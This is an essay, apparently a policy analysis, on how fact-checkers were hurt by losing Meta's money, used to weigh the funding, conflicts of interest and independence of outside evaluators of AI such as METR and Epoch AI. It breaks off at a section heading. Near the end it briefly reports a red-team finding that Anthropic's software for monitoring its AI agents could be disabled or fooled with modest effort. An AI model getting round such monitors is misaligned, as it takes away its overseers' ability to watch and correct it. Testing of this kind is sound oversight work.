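A census of projects counts a team of two the same as a newsroom of fifty, and it misses projects that shrink without closing. The Dispatch, a conservative American site, vowed to keep checking facts without Meta. Between October 2025 and June 2026 it updated its fact-check section once, although its editor said some of its other articles contained fact checks and that he hoped to restart the section. Several of the new American projects are local newsrooms that have joined Gigafact, a scheme for publishing short "fact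 briefs" with yes-or-no answers. These are useful additions, but ten new projects of this size wouldn't replace the work of ten established organisations.

Fact-checkers' output seems to have fallen modestly. Ryan counted about 38,000 articles with ClaimReview, a tag that identifies fact checks for search engines, in the first five months of 2025, down from 40,500 in the same months of 2024. Elections in 72 countries may have raised the 2024 count, which would explain some of the 6% fall. The count also misses the many fact-checkers who don't use the tag.

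The IFCN's members also covered fewer subjects. The share that checked claims about climate science fell by about 20 percentage points, and the share fell for every other topic on the list too. It's unclear whether members had to narrow their work or chose to.

Yet 62% of the IFCN's respondents reported larger audiences in 2025, and only 13.9% reported smaller ones. Short videos may explain much of this, since 72.3% named them among the best ways to reach new people. Francisco reported another explanation from Dulamkhorloo Baatar, founder of the Mongolian Fact-Checking Center, who said fact-checkers are "probably trying more when we are in survival mode". The audience figures are self-reported and don't show how large the gains were. A larger audience also doesn't bring in money for salaries if the articles are free, as they are at 96.4% of these organisations.

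### Organisations that lost platform income

Logically Facts is the clearest case of a fact-checker closing after it lost platform contracts. It was the Irish subsidiary of Logically, a British company that had raised almost £30 million from investors. Logically Facts' *About us* lists its work for Meta's programme and for TikTok in Europe. Both platforms stopped working with the company for "commercial reasons", according to UKTN's *AI fact-checker Logically sold off in administration deal* (2025).

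Logically had laid off dozens of people by February 2025, according to Sifted's *Fact-checker Logically files for administration after losing TikTok and Meta contracts* (2025). In July it went into a pre-pack administration, a British insolvency procedure in which a company arranges the sale of its assets before administrators take over. A firm headed by a former director bought the technology and brand, and more than 40 people kept their jobs, but Logically Facts stopped publishing fact checks.

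Logically's contract losses show that the damage extended beyond Meta's American partners, since Meta was still running its programme in Europe. But Logically was an unusual fact-checker, with venture investors, who expect fast growth, and contracts with public bodies as well as private ones. Losing the platform contracts was probably the main reason it failed, but a small charity with the same losses might have carried on at a lower cost.

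The Mongolian Fact-Checking Center kept operating after Meta scaled back the contract that had been its main source of revenue. Baatar turned to government organisations and private companies, including the police for a project on online scams. She also had to deal with the loss of American aid at a journalism centre she runs. Baatar says the fact-checkers have protected their editorial independence, but an organisation that needs the government's cooperation to survive has a new reason to be cautious when it checks the government's claims. The search for new income may have made the fact-checking centre less fragile but more exposed to payment bias.

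PolitiFact appealed to its readers. In *Meta breaks up with fact-checkers. Here’s how it affects PolitiFact*, Sanders thanked them for their donations in the week of Meta's announcement and said that this revenue had become "all the more important". Few organisations can live on donations alone. At the conference Jacobson covered, Peter Erdelyi, a media executive in Budapest, said that only two or three of the 20 organisations he had studied do.

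Check Your Fact, a project of the conservative Daily Caller, stopped updating in April 2025, three months after Meta's announcement. The timing is consistent with a loss of platform money, but it is weak evidence on its own because other fact-checking operations ended in the same period for different reasons.

The best known of these was the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker column, which had run for almost 20 years. Its writer, Glenn Kessler, took a buyout in July 2025 while the paper was cutting staff, and the *Post* didn't replace him. Kessler later warned other fact-checkers against depending on "the whims of one entity", but nothing suggests that a platform's decision ended his own column.

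Some broadcasters had begun to reorganise their fact-checking before Meta's announcement. In 2023 the BBC replaced its Reality Check unit with BBC Verify, which concentrates on authenticating images and video. Australia's ABC later similarly replaced the fact-checking unit it ran with RMIT University. *The collapse of trust in facts* (Watt and Riedlinger, 2026) attributes both changes to a flood of suspected AI-generated material and to news that moves too fast for traditional fact-checking, neither of which involves platform funding.

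### Lower fees and the word "collapse"

Meta cut some fact-checking payments before it ended any national programme. Huang and Varnham O'Regan reported in *Meta Cuts Funding for Fact-Checking on WhatsApp as Elections Loom* that the company was paying news organisations less to check claims on WhatsApp in 2024, a year of elections around the world.

After the American exit, the IFCN expected Meta to phase out the programme worldwide by 2026. Instead, Meta renewed many of its foreign contracts to the end of 2026, often for significantly less money, according to Indicator's *An 18-month study found that fact-checking on Facebook reduced engagement*. Meta confirmed to XYZ, for *Meta's fact-checking U-turn*, that its two Polish partners, Demagog and AFP Polska, stayed in the programme.

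Meta cut its Indian partners' fees by between a third and a half for six months, according to two people with knowledge of the talks cited in The Hindu's *Meta to cut pay outs to fact-checking partners in India* (2026). A partner that got half its income from Meta would therefore lose between 17% and 25% of its total income. Smaller organisations that only do fact-checking would find it hardest to survive, according to The Wire's *Meta to slash fees of fact-checking partners in India by upto 50%*. The IFCN's figures don't yet include these cuts, because its latest survey covers income only up to December 2025.

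More than half of the IFCN's respondents were still in Meta's programme in 2025, and slightly more were working with TikTok than the year before. Watt and Riedlinger therefore overstate the loss across the field when they write that other platforms followed Meta and that voluntary funding "vanished", though their description fits Logically Facts and the American programme, where ten partners lost their contracts. They also write that the fact-checking community shrank, and the census does show a small decline. But the IFCN's membership may have grown, since its response rates imply about 182 members in early 2026, up from 175 a year earlier.

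About 95% of fact-checking projects are still operating, so "collapse" is too strong a word for what has happened so far. But fees and jobs fell, fact-checkers covered a narrower range of subjects, and closures rose sharply from a low level. The decline may continue, since many of Meta's renewed contracts expire at the end of December 2026, and the Latin American trial of Community Notes, which Mantzarlis covered in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (2026), could lead to further cuts.

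## Whether dependence on platforms explains the damage

Premise 2 is that fact-checkers suffered because they relied on funders who left. Alternatively, politicians hostile to fact-checking may have done the damage, or funding for this kind of work may have become scarce everywhere at once. Meta's reasons for leaving are a useful starting point for judging between these explanations.

### Meta's reasons and the critics' reading

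Zuckerberg gave several reasons in his video of 7 January 2025, and only some of them concerned fact-checkers. He said that Meta's moderation systems made too many mistakes and that wrongly censoring even 1% of posts would affect millions of people. He called the recent elections a "cultural tipping point" towards free speech. He also accused the fact-checkers of political bias, as Catalanello and Sanders reported.

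Some evidence supports the complaint about mistakes. Meta estimated that around 20% of its post removals in December 2024 may have been errors, according to XYZ. But Meta, not the fact-checkers, removed those posts, so the high error rate was a good reason to fix the removal systems but not to cancel the fact-checkers' contracts.

Indicator pointed out that Zuckerberg offered no evidence for the charge of bias. *The Art of the (Platform) Deal* cites the nearest thing to a test, a report that Meta filed under European law. Meta had reduced the reach of 13,876,973 pieces of content in the EU because of fact-checkers' ratings, and it reversed 1,849 of those decisions, or about 0.01%. That was the lowest reversal rate for any category of content whose reach it reduced.

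These figures are limited evidence against frequent wrong ratings. Most of those 13.9 million items must have been copies that software matched to a far smaller number of articles, and many users may not have bothered to appeal. The figures also don't cover the United States or show whether fact-checkers chose mostly one party's claims to check, which they could do while getting every verdict right.

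Zuckerberg's critics also had evidence that the programme worked. A member of a team led by researchers at Sciences Po, a university in Paris, spent 18 months as a fact-checker at AFP's French unit and recorded 944 false or misleading stories. The team compared stories that AFP checked with similar ones it didn't check, and found that a fact check could reduce a story's reach on Facebook. However, the selection of stories wasn't random. AFP dropped some when it couldn't find definitive evidence, and those may spread differently anyway.

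The critics' own explanation is that Meta was bargaining with the incoming president. Donald Trump had threatened to send Zuckerberg to prison, and the two had met at Trump's Florida home after the election. When a reporter asked Trump whether the announcement was a response to his threats, he answered, "Probably, yeah." Trump had every reason to take the credit, so his answer is poor evidence of what Zuckerberg was thinking. The timing is better evidence, and so is Meta's decision to keep the programme running abroad. (Zuckerberg did say that the loss of trust was worst "in the U.S.", which would explain the same pattern.)

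Meta had also begun to retreat earlier. Republicans were angry that Facebook had briefly limited the spread of a story about Hunter Biden, the former president's son, and Zuckerberg responded by ending the practice of reducing a post's reach while it waited for a fact check. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* describes this change as the first step towards the exit. Platformer's *How Meta’s take on Community Notes misses the mark* attributes the exit to both fear of Trump and frustration with high error rates. That seems about right, although only the fear explains why fact-checkers were among the things Meta gave up.

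Political pressure may explain why Meta left, but its leaving hurt fact-checkers because they depended on its money. Trump's threats against Zuckerberg cost PolitiFact money only because Zuckerberg's company was paying PolitiFact. Political pressure and dependence on platforms are therefore at least partly compatible explanations.

Hostility that harmed fact-checkers directly could also explain the damage. The International Fact-Checking Network's survey for 2025 found that lawsuits affected 20.4% of organisations, up from 16.4%, and that nearly three in ten faced pressure or interference from a government. Legal bills may well have hurt a few of them badly. But the share reporting harassment or threats fell from 78% to 65% in the same year that incomes dropped, so direct hostility is unlikely to be the main cause of the financial damage.

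### Why one decision was enough

No American law required Meta to work with fact-checkers, so only its contracts held it to the programme. Resuming the programme would now also hurt Meta politically. Soon after taking office, Trump signed an executive order on "federal censorship" that, according to *The Art of the (Platform) Deal*, specifically targets the use of platform-supported fact-checkers.

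Meta was also the only possible buyer for much of what its partners sold. They could offer an article to a newspaper, but only Meta had a use for a rating attached to a Facebook post. TikTok bought similar work on a smaller scale, and X relied on its users instead. A partner that lost its Meta contract therefore couldn't sell the same product to a competitor.

Meta also had a cheaper substitute in Community Notes, whose contributors work for free. Renée DiResta and Alexios Mantzarlis called this unpaid "data labor" in a comment to the Oversight Board, a body that Meta funds to review its moderation decisions. Community Notes let Meta drop the fact-checkers and still point to something it was doing about false posts. That probably mattered more than the savings, which can hardly have been the main attraction because the fact-checkers' fees were trivial for Meta. An AI developer that wanted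 to drop its outside testers could point to its own safety staff in the same way.

### What Community Notes covers

The fullest account of the system is in the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, an advisory opinion from March 2026. Contributors must be over 18 and have an account more than six months old. Meta admits them gradually and at random from a waiting list. A contributor writes a note on a post and links to a source, and other contributors rate the note as helpful or unhelpful.

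Software adapted from X's system decides whether the public sees the note. It uses past ratings to identify contributors who usually disagree, and publishes a note only when enough of them find it helpful, so many favourable ratings from like-minded people may not be enough to publish it. The software has no information about what the contributors disagree on. A technical expert told the Board that in some countries the main division the software detects might be over a soccer star, in which case agreement across it would not indicate political balance.

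Notes have a wider scope than fact-checks did, since they can appear on opinions and on politicians' posts, which Meta had put off limits to fact-checkers. But a note doesn't reduce a post's reach, and people whose posts repeatedly get notes face no penalty.

Most of the evidence on how well such systems work comes from X, which has run one for longer. In one study that the Board cites, only 8.3% of proposed notes on X were published, after an average delay of 26 hours. Another put the average delay at 65.7 hours. Notes may be no slower than Facebook's fact checks, which took three days on average according to the company's own leaked figure, though critics often complain about the delay. Coverage is the bigger problem. A further study found that, of the misleading posts on X that had an accurate note waiting, 74% never displayed it to users.

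Coverage on Instagram looks much worse. Mantzarlis took the Instagram posts that AFP's American bureau had fact-checked since April 2025 and found notes on 3.0% of them, compared with 20.5% for X. The posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. The count is simple, but Mantzarlis isn't a neutral observer, because he helped launch Facebook's programme in 2016, when he directed the International Fact-Checking Network.

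Meta replied that on a given day it labels twice as many posts with notes as the old American programme did, and that its system needs time to mature. Both sets of figures can be correct, because contributors may be writing notes on posts that fact-checkers would not have chosen. A note on a misleading celebrity photograph counts as much in Meta's total as one on a vaccine rumour. AFP's list is a fair test of whether notes replace professional fact-checking, but a less fair one of whether they are useful. Meta's point about time is somewhat plausible given the higher rate on X, though even there about four in five of the posts had no note.

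Notes also rely partly on the fact-checking they replaced. *The Art of the (Platform) Deal* cites a study by the Spanish fact-checker Maldita in which fact checks were the third most common source in X's notes, after Wikipedia and other posts on X. The Board expects contributors to have fewer reliable sources to link to if support for fact-checkers falls. If the Board is right, notes could get worse as fact-checkers shrink, and Meta's count of labels might not show it.

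### Whether all the money shrank at once

Fact-checkers also lost funding from sources other than Meta. The end of USAID, the American government's foreign aid agency, reduced spending on media around the world, particularly in Eastern Europe, Asia, Africa and Latin America, according to the International Fact-Checking Network. Francisco reports that Angie Drobnic Holan, the network's director, named two "headwinds", the end of USAID and political pressure on the platforms. Poynter's *Fact-checkers reached more people in 2025. That didn't help their finances* reports that some fact-checkers also had grants from the National Endowment for Democracy, an American body that supports civil society abroad, suspended. It also mentions a nonprofit where five reporters left and were not replaced.

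The survey for 2025 puts a rough limit on how much of the damage lost platform contracts could have caused. Even if every organisation that lost a platform agreement also lost income, about 60% of the organisations with falling income had not lost one. That figure could fall to about 42%, because another 8% of respondents weren't sure whether they had lost an agreement. Lower fees on surviving contracts may explain some of the remaining losses, but hardly all of them.

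Grants supplied almost the same average share of income in 2025 as in 2024, but this doesn't rule out aid cuts as a cause of the damage, because a steady share of a smaller total is less money. If an organisation's income fell from 100 to 85 while grants went from 45.3% of it to 46.2%, its grant money would drop from 45.3 to 39.3, or by 13%. The averages for the two years also aren't really comparable, so the steady share can't be used to tell whether grant funding fell.

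USAID spent its money abroad, so the effect of Meta's departure alone is easiest to see among its ten American partners. Those that relied on the programme lost income because of it. In Africa and much of Asia, Meta's programme continued while American aid stopped. Yet the census recorded similar small declines in the United States and worldwide, which does not support the idea that Meta's exit did far more harm than everything else.

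The aid cuts and Meta's exit were also linked. The change of government in Washington ended USAID and probably gave Meta its reason to leave. A fact-checker that got half its income from a technology company and half from an aid agency was exposed to the same election through both funders, though it would have looked well diversified in 2024. In the terms of the earlier calculation, the correlation between the funders' departures was much higher than anyone would have guessed from their lines of work.

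Premise 2 therefore needs rewording. Reliance on platforms explains the losses of Meta's American partners, most of what happened to Logically Facts, and an unknown share of the losses elsewhere. Reliance on a few large funders, including governments, explains much more. This broader premise blames technology companies less, but it is more worrying for an AI evaluator that hopes to secure its funding by replacing a developer's money with a government's.

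### How far European law protected the programme

Europe looks like a natural experiment. Meta ran the same programme there and in the United States, and ended it in the United States, where no law prevented this. In Europe, Meta has to comply with the Digital Services Act. For platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, Article 34 requires an assessment of the "systemic risks" their services create, and Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026).

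Those articles do not require fact-checkers. In January 2025 a European Commission spokesman said that platforms could choose their own method as long as it worked, according to The Brussels Times' *EU 'categorically rejects' Mark Zuckerberg's accusations of censorship*. But he added that Meta would have to carry out a risk assessment before bringing Community Notes to the EU. Agence Europe's *If Meta platform changes its content management policy in EU* reported that Meta would also have to send that assessment to the Commission.

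The EU also has a code of conduct on disinformation, which includes commitments on working with fact-checkers. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2025), outside auditors check each year whether the largest platforms have kept the commitments they signed, but any signatory may withdraw. Since July 2025 the Commission has used the code as a benchmark for judging whether platforms comply with the Act. These rules make leaving awkward and expensive for Meta but don't forbid it.

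Some evidence suggests that this mattered. Mikołaj Rogalewicz, a Polish disinformation specialist, told XYZ that the Act was one of the key reasons Meta had stayed. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in early 2025 that Community Notes would launch "elsewhere" in 2026 and that Meta would work with European regulators on such changes, according to Zašto ne's *Why professional fact checking matters* (2026). His promise to work with regulators suggests that Meta could not ignore them.

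But Meta also kept the programme going in India, Mongolia and dozens of other countries where the Digital Services Act doesn't apply. It ended the programme only in the United States, which differed from the other countries at least as much in its politics as in its laws. Law is a plausible reason why Meta has been slow to change course in Europe, but it doesn't explain much about why the programme survived 2025.

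The rules also failed to protect fact-checkers' income. In its *2nd DSA annual report*, the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN), which represents fact-checkers in the region, complained that Meta had "severely slashed" its partners' pay and withdrawn important support. The EFCSN's members have an obvious interest in saying so, but Indicator separately found that Meta was often paying much less under its renewed contracts. A platform can satisfy a duty to reduce risks while buying fewer fact checks at a lower price. AI audit laws could have the same gap if they require an audit but let the company set the budget for it.

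Other companies also reduced their written commitments. Platforms cut their commitments under the code by 31% in early 2025, according to Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*, and Microsoft dropped the fact-checking measures entirely. The code was due to gain legal weight that summer, which suggests that companies were withdrawing promises that had been easy to make when they had less legal force. In *Accountability in name only*, Botan (2026) examined how Meta, Google, Microsoft and TikTok worked with fact-checkers and found that the remaining transparency commitments were still "largely unfulfilled".

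European officials can still get results when they press hard. In late July 2026, about 72,000 people crossed from Morocco into Ceuta, a Spanish enclave in North Africa, after a false rumour spread online that the border was open. At least 80 people died. Within two weeks, Meta and TikTok had agreed to set up an emergency channel for working with fact-checkers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta and TikTok agree to fact-check border content after Ceuta tragedy*). The agreement was voluntary, though the EU did not rule out compelling the companies to do more (Citizen Digital, *Meta, TikTok agree to boost fact-checking after Ceuta migrant rush*). The Act gave Meta good reason to cooperate. However, an emergency channel doesn't provide fact-checkers with a steady income, and the companies could presumably drop it as easily as they adopted it.

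### The test in Latin America

Meta chose Latin America for its first test of Community Notes outside the United States. Since 9 September 2026, users in 16 Spanish-speaking countries, including Mexico and Argentina, have been able to sign up as contributors. Other users can't see the notes during the test. Meta has given no date for a full launch. *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (Bell, 2026) reported that the company had suggested its work with traditional fact-checkers could end.

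The choice of countries loosely fits the idea that regulation slows Meta down. Language doesn't explain the choice. The American version of Community Notes already worked in Spanish, French and Portuguese, so Meta could have started in Spain, France or Brazil, but it left out Brazil, its largest market in Latin America. Politics may also have played a part. AFP noted in a report published by Geo News that right-wing politicians, who tend to favour looser regulation, have recently made large gains in Latin American elections.

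In a March opinion, the Oversight Board recommended keeping notes out of countries with repressive governments and weak civil societies until Meta could show that it protected contributors' privacy. It also advised against introducing them during crises, or where organised disinformation networks have a long record. In its June reply, *Community Notes PAO* (2026), Meta accepted the main recommendation only in part and promised to consider the Board's criteria. Nicaragua, one of the most repressive states in the region, is among the 16 test countries. Meta could argue that a test with hidden notes isn't a launch, but a contributor there may face some risk even if no one else can read the note.

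In March the Board took no position on whether Meta should keep its fact-checkers, because Meta hadn't asked. After the test began, it was blunter and urged Meta not to treat notes as "a direct replacement for fact-checking". LatamChequea, a network of 47 fact-checking projects in the region, made the same request. Meta doesn't have to follow either request. Its Latin American partners have had a warning that its American partners lacked in 2024, but their position is otherwise similar.

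### Whether taking the money was a mistake

Someone could accept all this and still think the fact-checkers chose well. Meta's money paid for work that might not otherwise have happened, and losing it may only have returned them to where they would have been without it. *The Art of the (Platform) Deal* credits Meta's steady payments with making fact checks, media-literacy campaigns, lobbying and new technology possible.

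Some invented numbers show how strong this objection is. Suppose a fact-checker with five staff signs a contract with a platform, employs twelve people for six years, then loses the contract and shrinks to four. Compared with staying at five throughout, it gains 42 staff-years of work during the contract (seven extra people for six years) and loses one staff-year every year afterwards, so the loss would take 42 years to cancel the gain. If the organisation closed altogether, it would lose five staff-years a year, which would cancel the gain in a little over eight years. On these numbers, refusing the money makes sense only if the risk of closure is high or the organisation could have grown in some other way.

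Many projects did grow in other ways, since about two-thirds of those worldwide had no contract with Meta in early 2025. Extra staff are also less valuable if the funder decides what they work on. Meta paid only for checks it could attach to posts, and it exempted politicians from fact-checking. In 2025, as Meta's share of fact-checkers' funding apparently shrank, the proportion of organisations that focused on political claims rose from 11% to 19%, while the proportion that focused on non-political online falsehoods fell from 31.4% to 24.1%. A different mix of respondents could explain some of that change, but it is still what one would expect if platform money had been drawing fact-checkers away from politicians.

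Fact-checkers' wider work has held up better than *The Art of the (Platform) Deal* implied it would. In both 2024 and 2025, 67.2% of organisations ran a media-literacy programme, although some may have shrunk. This suggests that at least some of what fact-checkers built when funding was plentiful can outlast the platform contracts.

Accepting Meta's money was probably reasonable for most fact-checking organizations. Relying on the contracts to pay permanent staff was riskier because, at least in India, Meta could end them with a month's notice. A careful director would have set aside some of the fees, but a fixed price per article and a monthly cap may have left little to save.

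## Who pays for outside evaluation of AI

Premise 3 was that AI evaluators rely on a few parties for money or access, and that those parties are free to leave. The money is easier to trace. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, is the broadest attempt to trace it. The study collected all 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards, the reports in which developers describe how they tested a new model. It then matched each evaluation to the organisation behind it and to that organisation's funders.

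Developers did 68% of these evaluations themselves, and outsiders did the remaining 166 or so, a little over two per system card. The same outsiders recur across developers, and some get money from the developers whose models they help to evaluate. Most of the funding comes from a small group of foundations, companies and governments, and it is more concentrated than chance alone would produce.

Comparison with chance is a weak test, though, because foundations tend to specialise, so the funding of almost any small field would probably look concentrated. The study also counts evaluations rather than money. It can include only disclosed funding, so it may well understate payments from developers, whose contracts are often confidential. Its figures can't show how much any one evaluator would lose if a funder left, but some evaluators publish enough for a rough estimate.

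### METR's donors and its rule on gifts

METR's income comes almost entirely from donations. Its first large award came in October 2024 through the Audacious Project, a fundraising scheme housed at the conference organiser TED. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, the scheme raised about $38 million for a collaboration with the research institute RAND, of which about $17 million was for METR. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* reported commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. For comparison, Meta put its total spending on fact-checking worldwide, from 2016 to early 2022, at just over $100 million. (Donors may pay METR's $71 million over several years, so it isn't a yearly income.)

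METR names 17 donors or groups of donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and Britain's AI Security Institute. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI. The list gives no amounts, so one donor could be supplying half the money. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, isn't on the list. The list ends with "and many others", but it would be odd to leave out a major donor.

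METR has never accepted funding from AI companies. It does accept free tokens, the units developers use to measure model usage, and calls the quantity "significant". If a developer stopped supplying them, METR could pay to use the company's public models, so this part of its dependence is financial, but it couldn't buy access to unreleased models.

METR's rule on gifts from AI developers' employees has become stricter. In an earlier donation appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, METR was open to gifts from individual AI lab employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. In March 2026 it told the AI policy news site Transformer, for the article *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and "people we work directly with on major risk management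 decisions", and that in practice it had generally been stricter than that. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

The published rule therefore seems to have tightened after March 2026, though METR may have changed its practice earlier. The most likely reason is that Anthropic's staff had suddenly become wealthy. Holden Karnofsky, who led the writing of Anthropic's updated safety policy, had observed that the company's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might review its safety claims. The same policy required reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. An evaluator that took large gifts from Anthropic's employees might have struggled to convince anyone that it met this requirement, even if the donors set no conditions.

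The ban's wording doesn't cover investors or former employees, and it may not cover employees who give to a pooled fund whose managers choose the recipients. METR gets money from the pooled funds of Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and Transformer expects Longview to benefit from Anthropic employees' giving.

### Epoch AI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that tracks AI progress and builds benchmarks, standard sets of test problems for models. Its *Funders* is more informative than METR's list because it gives dates and amounts for donations of $70,000 or more. The amounts add up to these totals for June 2022 to October 2026.

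| Donor | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $47.8 million | 95.6% |
| Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1.2 million | 2.5% |
| All other donors with a stated amount | $1.0 million | 1.9% |

Coefficient's $22.7 million grant in October 2026 makes up nearly half of the total, but Coefficient's share would still be 92% without it. On the earlier measure of concentration, Epoch's donations score 0.91, compared with 0.415 for the imaginary evaluator with two large payers. Coefficient's share of Epoch's whole income must be lower than its share of these donations, because the total leaves out small gifts, one grant with no stated amount and Epoch's contract income.

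Under contract, Epoch has evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI, advised the British government and the European AI Office, and done research for an electricity institute and two investment firms. It tries to charge at least as much as commercial consultants so that donors don't subsidise its clients. Fact-checkers had no comparable range of buyers for the ratings they sold to Meta.

Epoch's reputation suffered because of its contract with OpenAI for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch released FrontierMath in November 2024 but didn't disclose OpenAI's role until December, when OpenAI announced o3, a model that had scored far higher on it than any earlier model. Epoch later explained that its contract had prevented it from revealing the arrangement sooner,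 and accepted that it should have pushed harder for permission to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

The harm came from the secrecy, because readers can allow for a conflict of interest only if they know about it, and for several weeks they had no way of knowing about this one. Nothing suggests that Epoch adjusted the benchmark to suit OpenAI, which had informally promised Epoch not to train on the problems. Epoch now promises to disclose every industry agreement that involves research sponsorship or data access. It still works for OpenAI, which commissioned an audit of FrontierMath's data in 2026.

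Epoch also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares, reasoning that these will rise in the scenarios where its work matters most. That's a sensible hedge against AI progressing faster than expected. It offers poor protection against losing donors whose wealth depends on AI, because a crash in AI shares would shrink both Epoch's reserves and its donors' fortunes.

### What developers pay evaluators

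OpenAI offers to pay its outside assessors regardless of what they find, but its published terms don't include the sums, so the offer is hard for outsiders to judge. An evaluator that gets 2% of its income from OpenAI can easily risk annoying the company, while one that gets 60% probably can't. The terms also show that payment is only part of OpenAI's leverage. A tester who needs written approval to publish has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI even after being paid.

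The four organisations that OpenAI has let work inside the company also have different finances. METR takes no money from AI developers, and Transluce waived a fee for its pilot. Goodfire, a start-up that studies the inner workings of models, raised $50 million in April 2025 from investors including Anthropic, so OpenAI's closest rival owns part of one of OpenAI's assessors. The stake is probably too small to matter much, but any bias it created would be towards harsher findings about OpenAI.

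Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of such financial ties, standard contract terms so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. Disclosure would be the easiest to adopt, and it would have prevented most of the trouble over FrontierMath.

### Government money

Governments pay for evaluation mainly through their own institutes, and Britain's initial funding was much larger than that of the United States. In 2023 Britain announced £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. In 2024 the US Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American institute, less than METR received from the Audacious Project that year.

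A public institute can run without a developer's fees or a foundation's grants, but it still needs staff. In an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that government institutes have "had a hard time keeping and retaining staff." Berger was making the case for philanthropy, but his claim is plausible given the salaries developers pay.

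Governments also rely on donors for some AI testing. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs entrepreneurs' donations, gave $200,000 to Apart Research for a six-month project to test models for manipulation on behalf of the European AI Office. It also paid for similar work by another nonprofit, FAR.AI, to help make the standards of the EU's AI Act enforceable. Donors were therefore paying for some of the tests used by a regulator with a legal duty to supervise AI companies. If they stopped paying, the regulator would have to find the money itself or go without those tests.

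### Whether the donors are independent of AI companies

Some critics argue that donations only move the problem, because the donors have financial or personal ties to the companies under examination. The newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs* makes this argument and estimates that Coefficient has supplied 30 to 40% of all tracked funding for AI safety research. The estimate is rough, and the article is careless with figures. It gives $336 million as Coefficient's spending on AI safety since 2017 and later as its spending on all causes since 2011, which Smith puts at $7 billion. Still, Coefficient has acknowledged that it provides too large a share of the field's funding.

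Most of Coefficient's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025, according to *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026). Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that over $200 million of this came from other donors, which makes the couple's share roughly four-fifths.

Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's earliest investors and served as a nonvoting observer on its board, according to a *New York Times* article. Matrice Jacobine (2026) excerpted the article in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* on the day Anthropic went public. Moskovitz told the newspaper that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety". According to Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, a secondary source, they moved a $500 million stake in the company into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025.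 If that is right, much of the gain will go to charity rather than to the couple.

An evaluator's report that delayed one of Anthropic's models might lower the value of shares the evaluator's funder holds, which raises a risk of payment bias. There is no evidence that Coefficient has ever punished a grantee for such a report. Moskovitz has publicly worried that Anthropic and AI in general are advancing too fast for society to control, so he may welcome a critical report.

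A fall in AI shares could also leave Coefficient with less to give, though the loss would probably not be ruinous. The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, had $7.94 billion in assets in 2024 and spent $377 million that year, according to ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*. At that rate the assets would last 21 years, even if they earned nothing. The Anthropic stake, at its 2025 value, was equal to about 6% of those assets. Both the exposure to Anthropic and the spending have since grown, however. By the time of Anthropic's listing, the couple's investment was expected to be worth billions, and Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026.

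Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has similar ties. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that he led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, is an observer on its board, and backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Epoch lists gifts from both Tallinn and the fund, and METR lists donations that the fund recommended. The newsletter praises METR for avoiding the dominant sources of AI safety money. This is mostly fair with regard to Coefficient, but METR has at least this one indirect link to an Anthropic investor.

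Tallinn is also the main funder of SaferAI, a nonprofit that scores AI companies on how they manage risk. SaferAI consistently ranks Anthropic first of the 12 companies it covers, as a sceptic would predict. It has also lowered Anthropic's score three times, from 2.2 out of 5 to the equivalent of 1.7. Neither is strong evidence of whether SaferAI favours Anthropic, because Anthropic could deserve its rank, and a lenient judge could still lower a score when everyone else could see the reason.

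Karnofsky co-founded the organisation that became Coefficient, now works at Anthropic, and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Transformer reported these ties in an article that disclosed Coefficient as the newsletter's own main funder. It found no evidence that Karnofsky has influenced Coefficient's grants since joining Anthropic. But his former colleagues decide much of the funding for organisations that examine Anthropic, a connection that an auditing firm would normally have to declare.

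*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably require METR to stop reviewing Anthropic altogether. That may be true of the rules, but METR's work on Anthropic has been critical. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), one of its researchers spent three weeks inside the company testing the software that monitors its AI agents, and disabled or fooled it "with modest effort". One critical report can't rule out bias in others, but it is some evidence that METR can criticise AI companies despite its social ties.

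### Donations after the Anthropic listing

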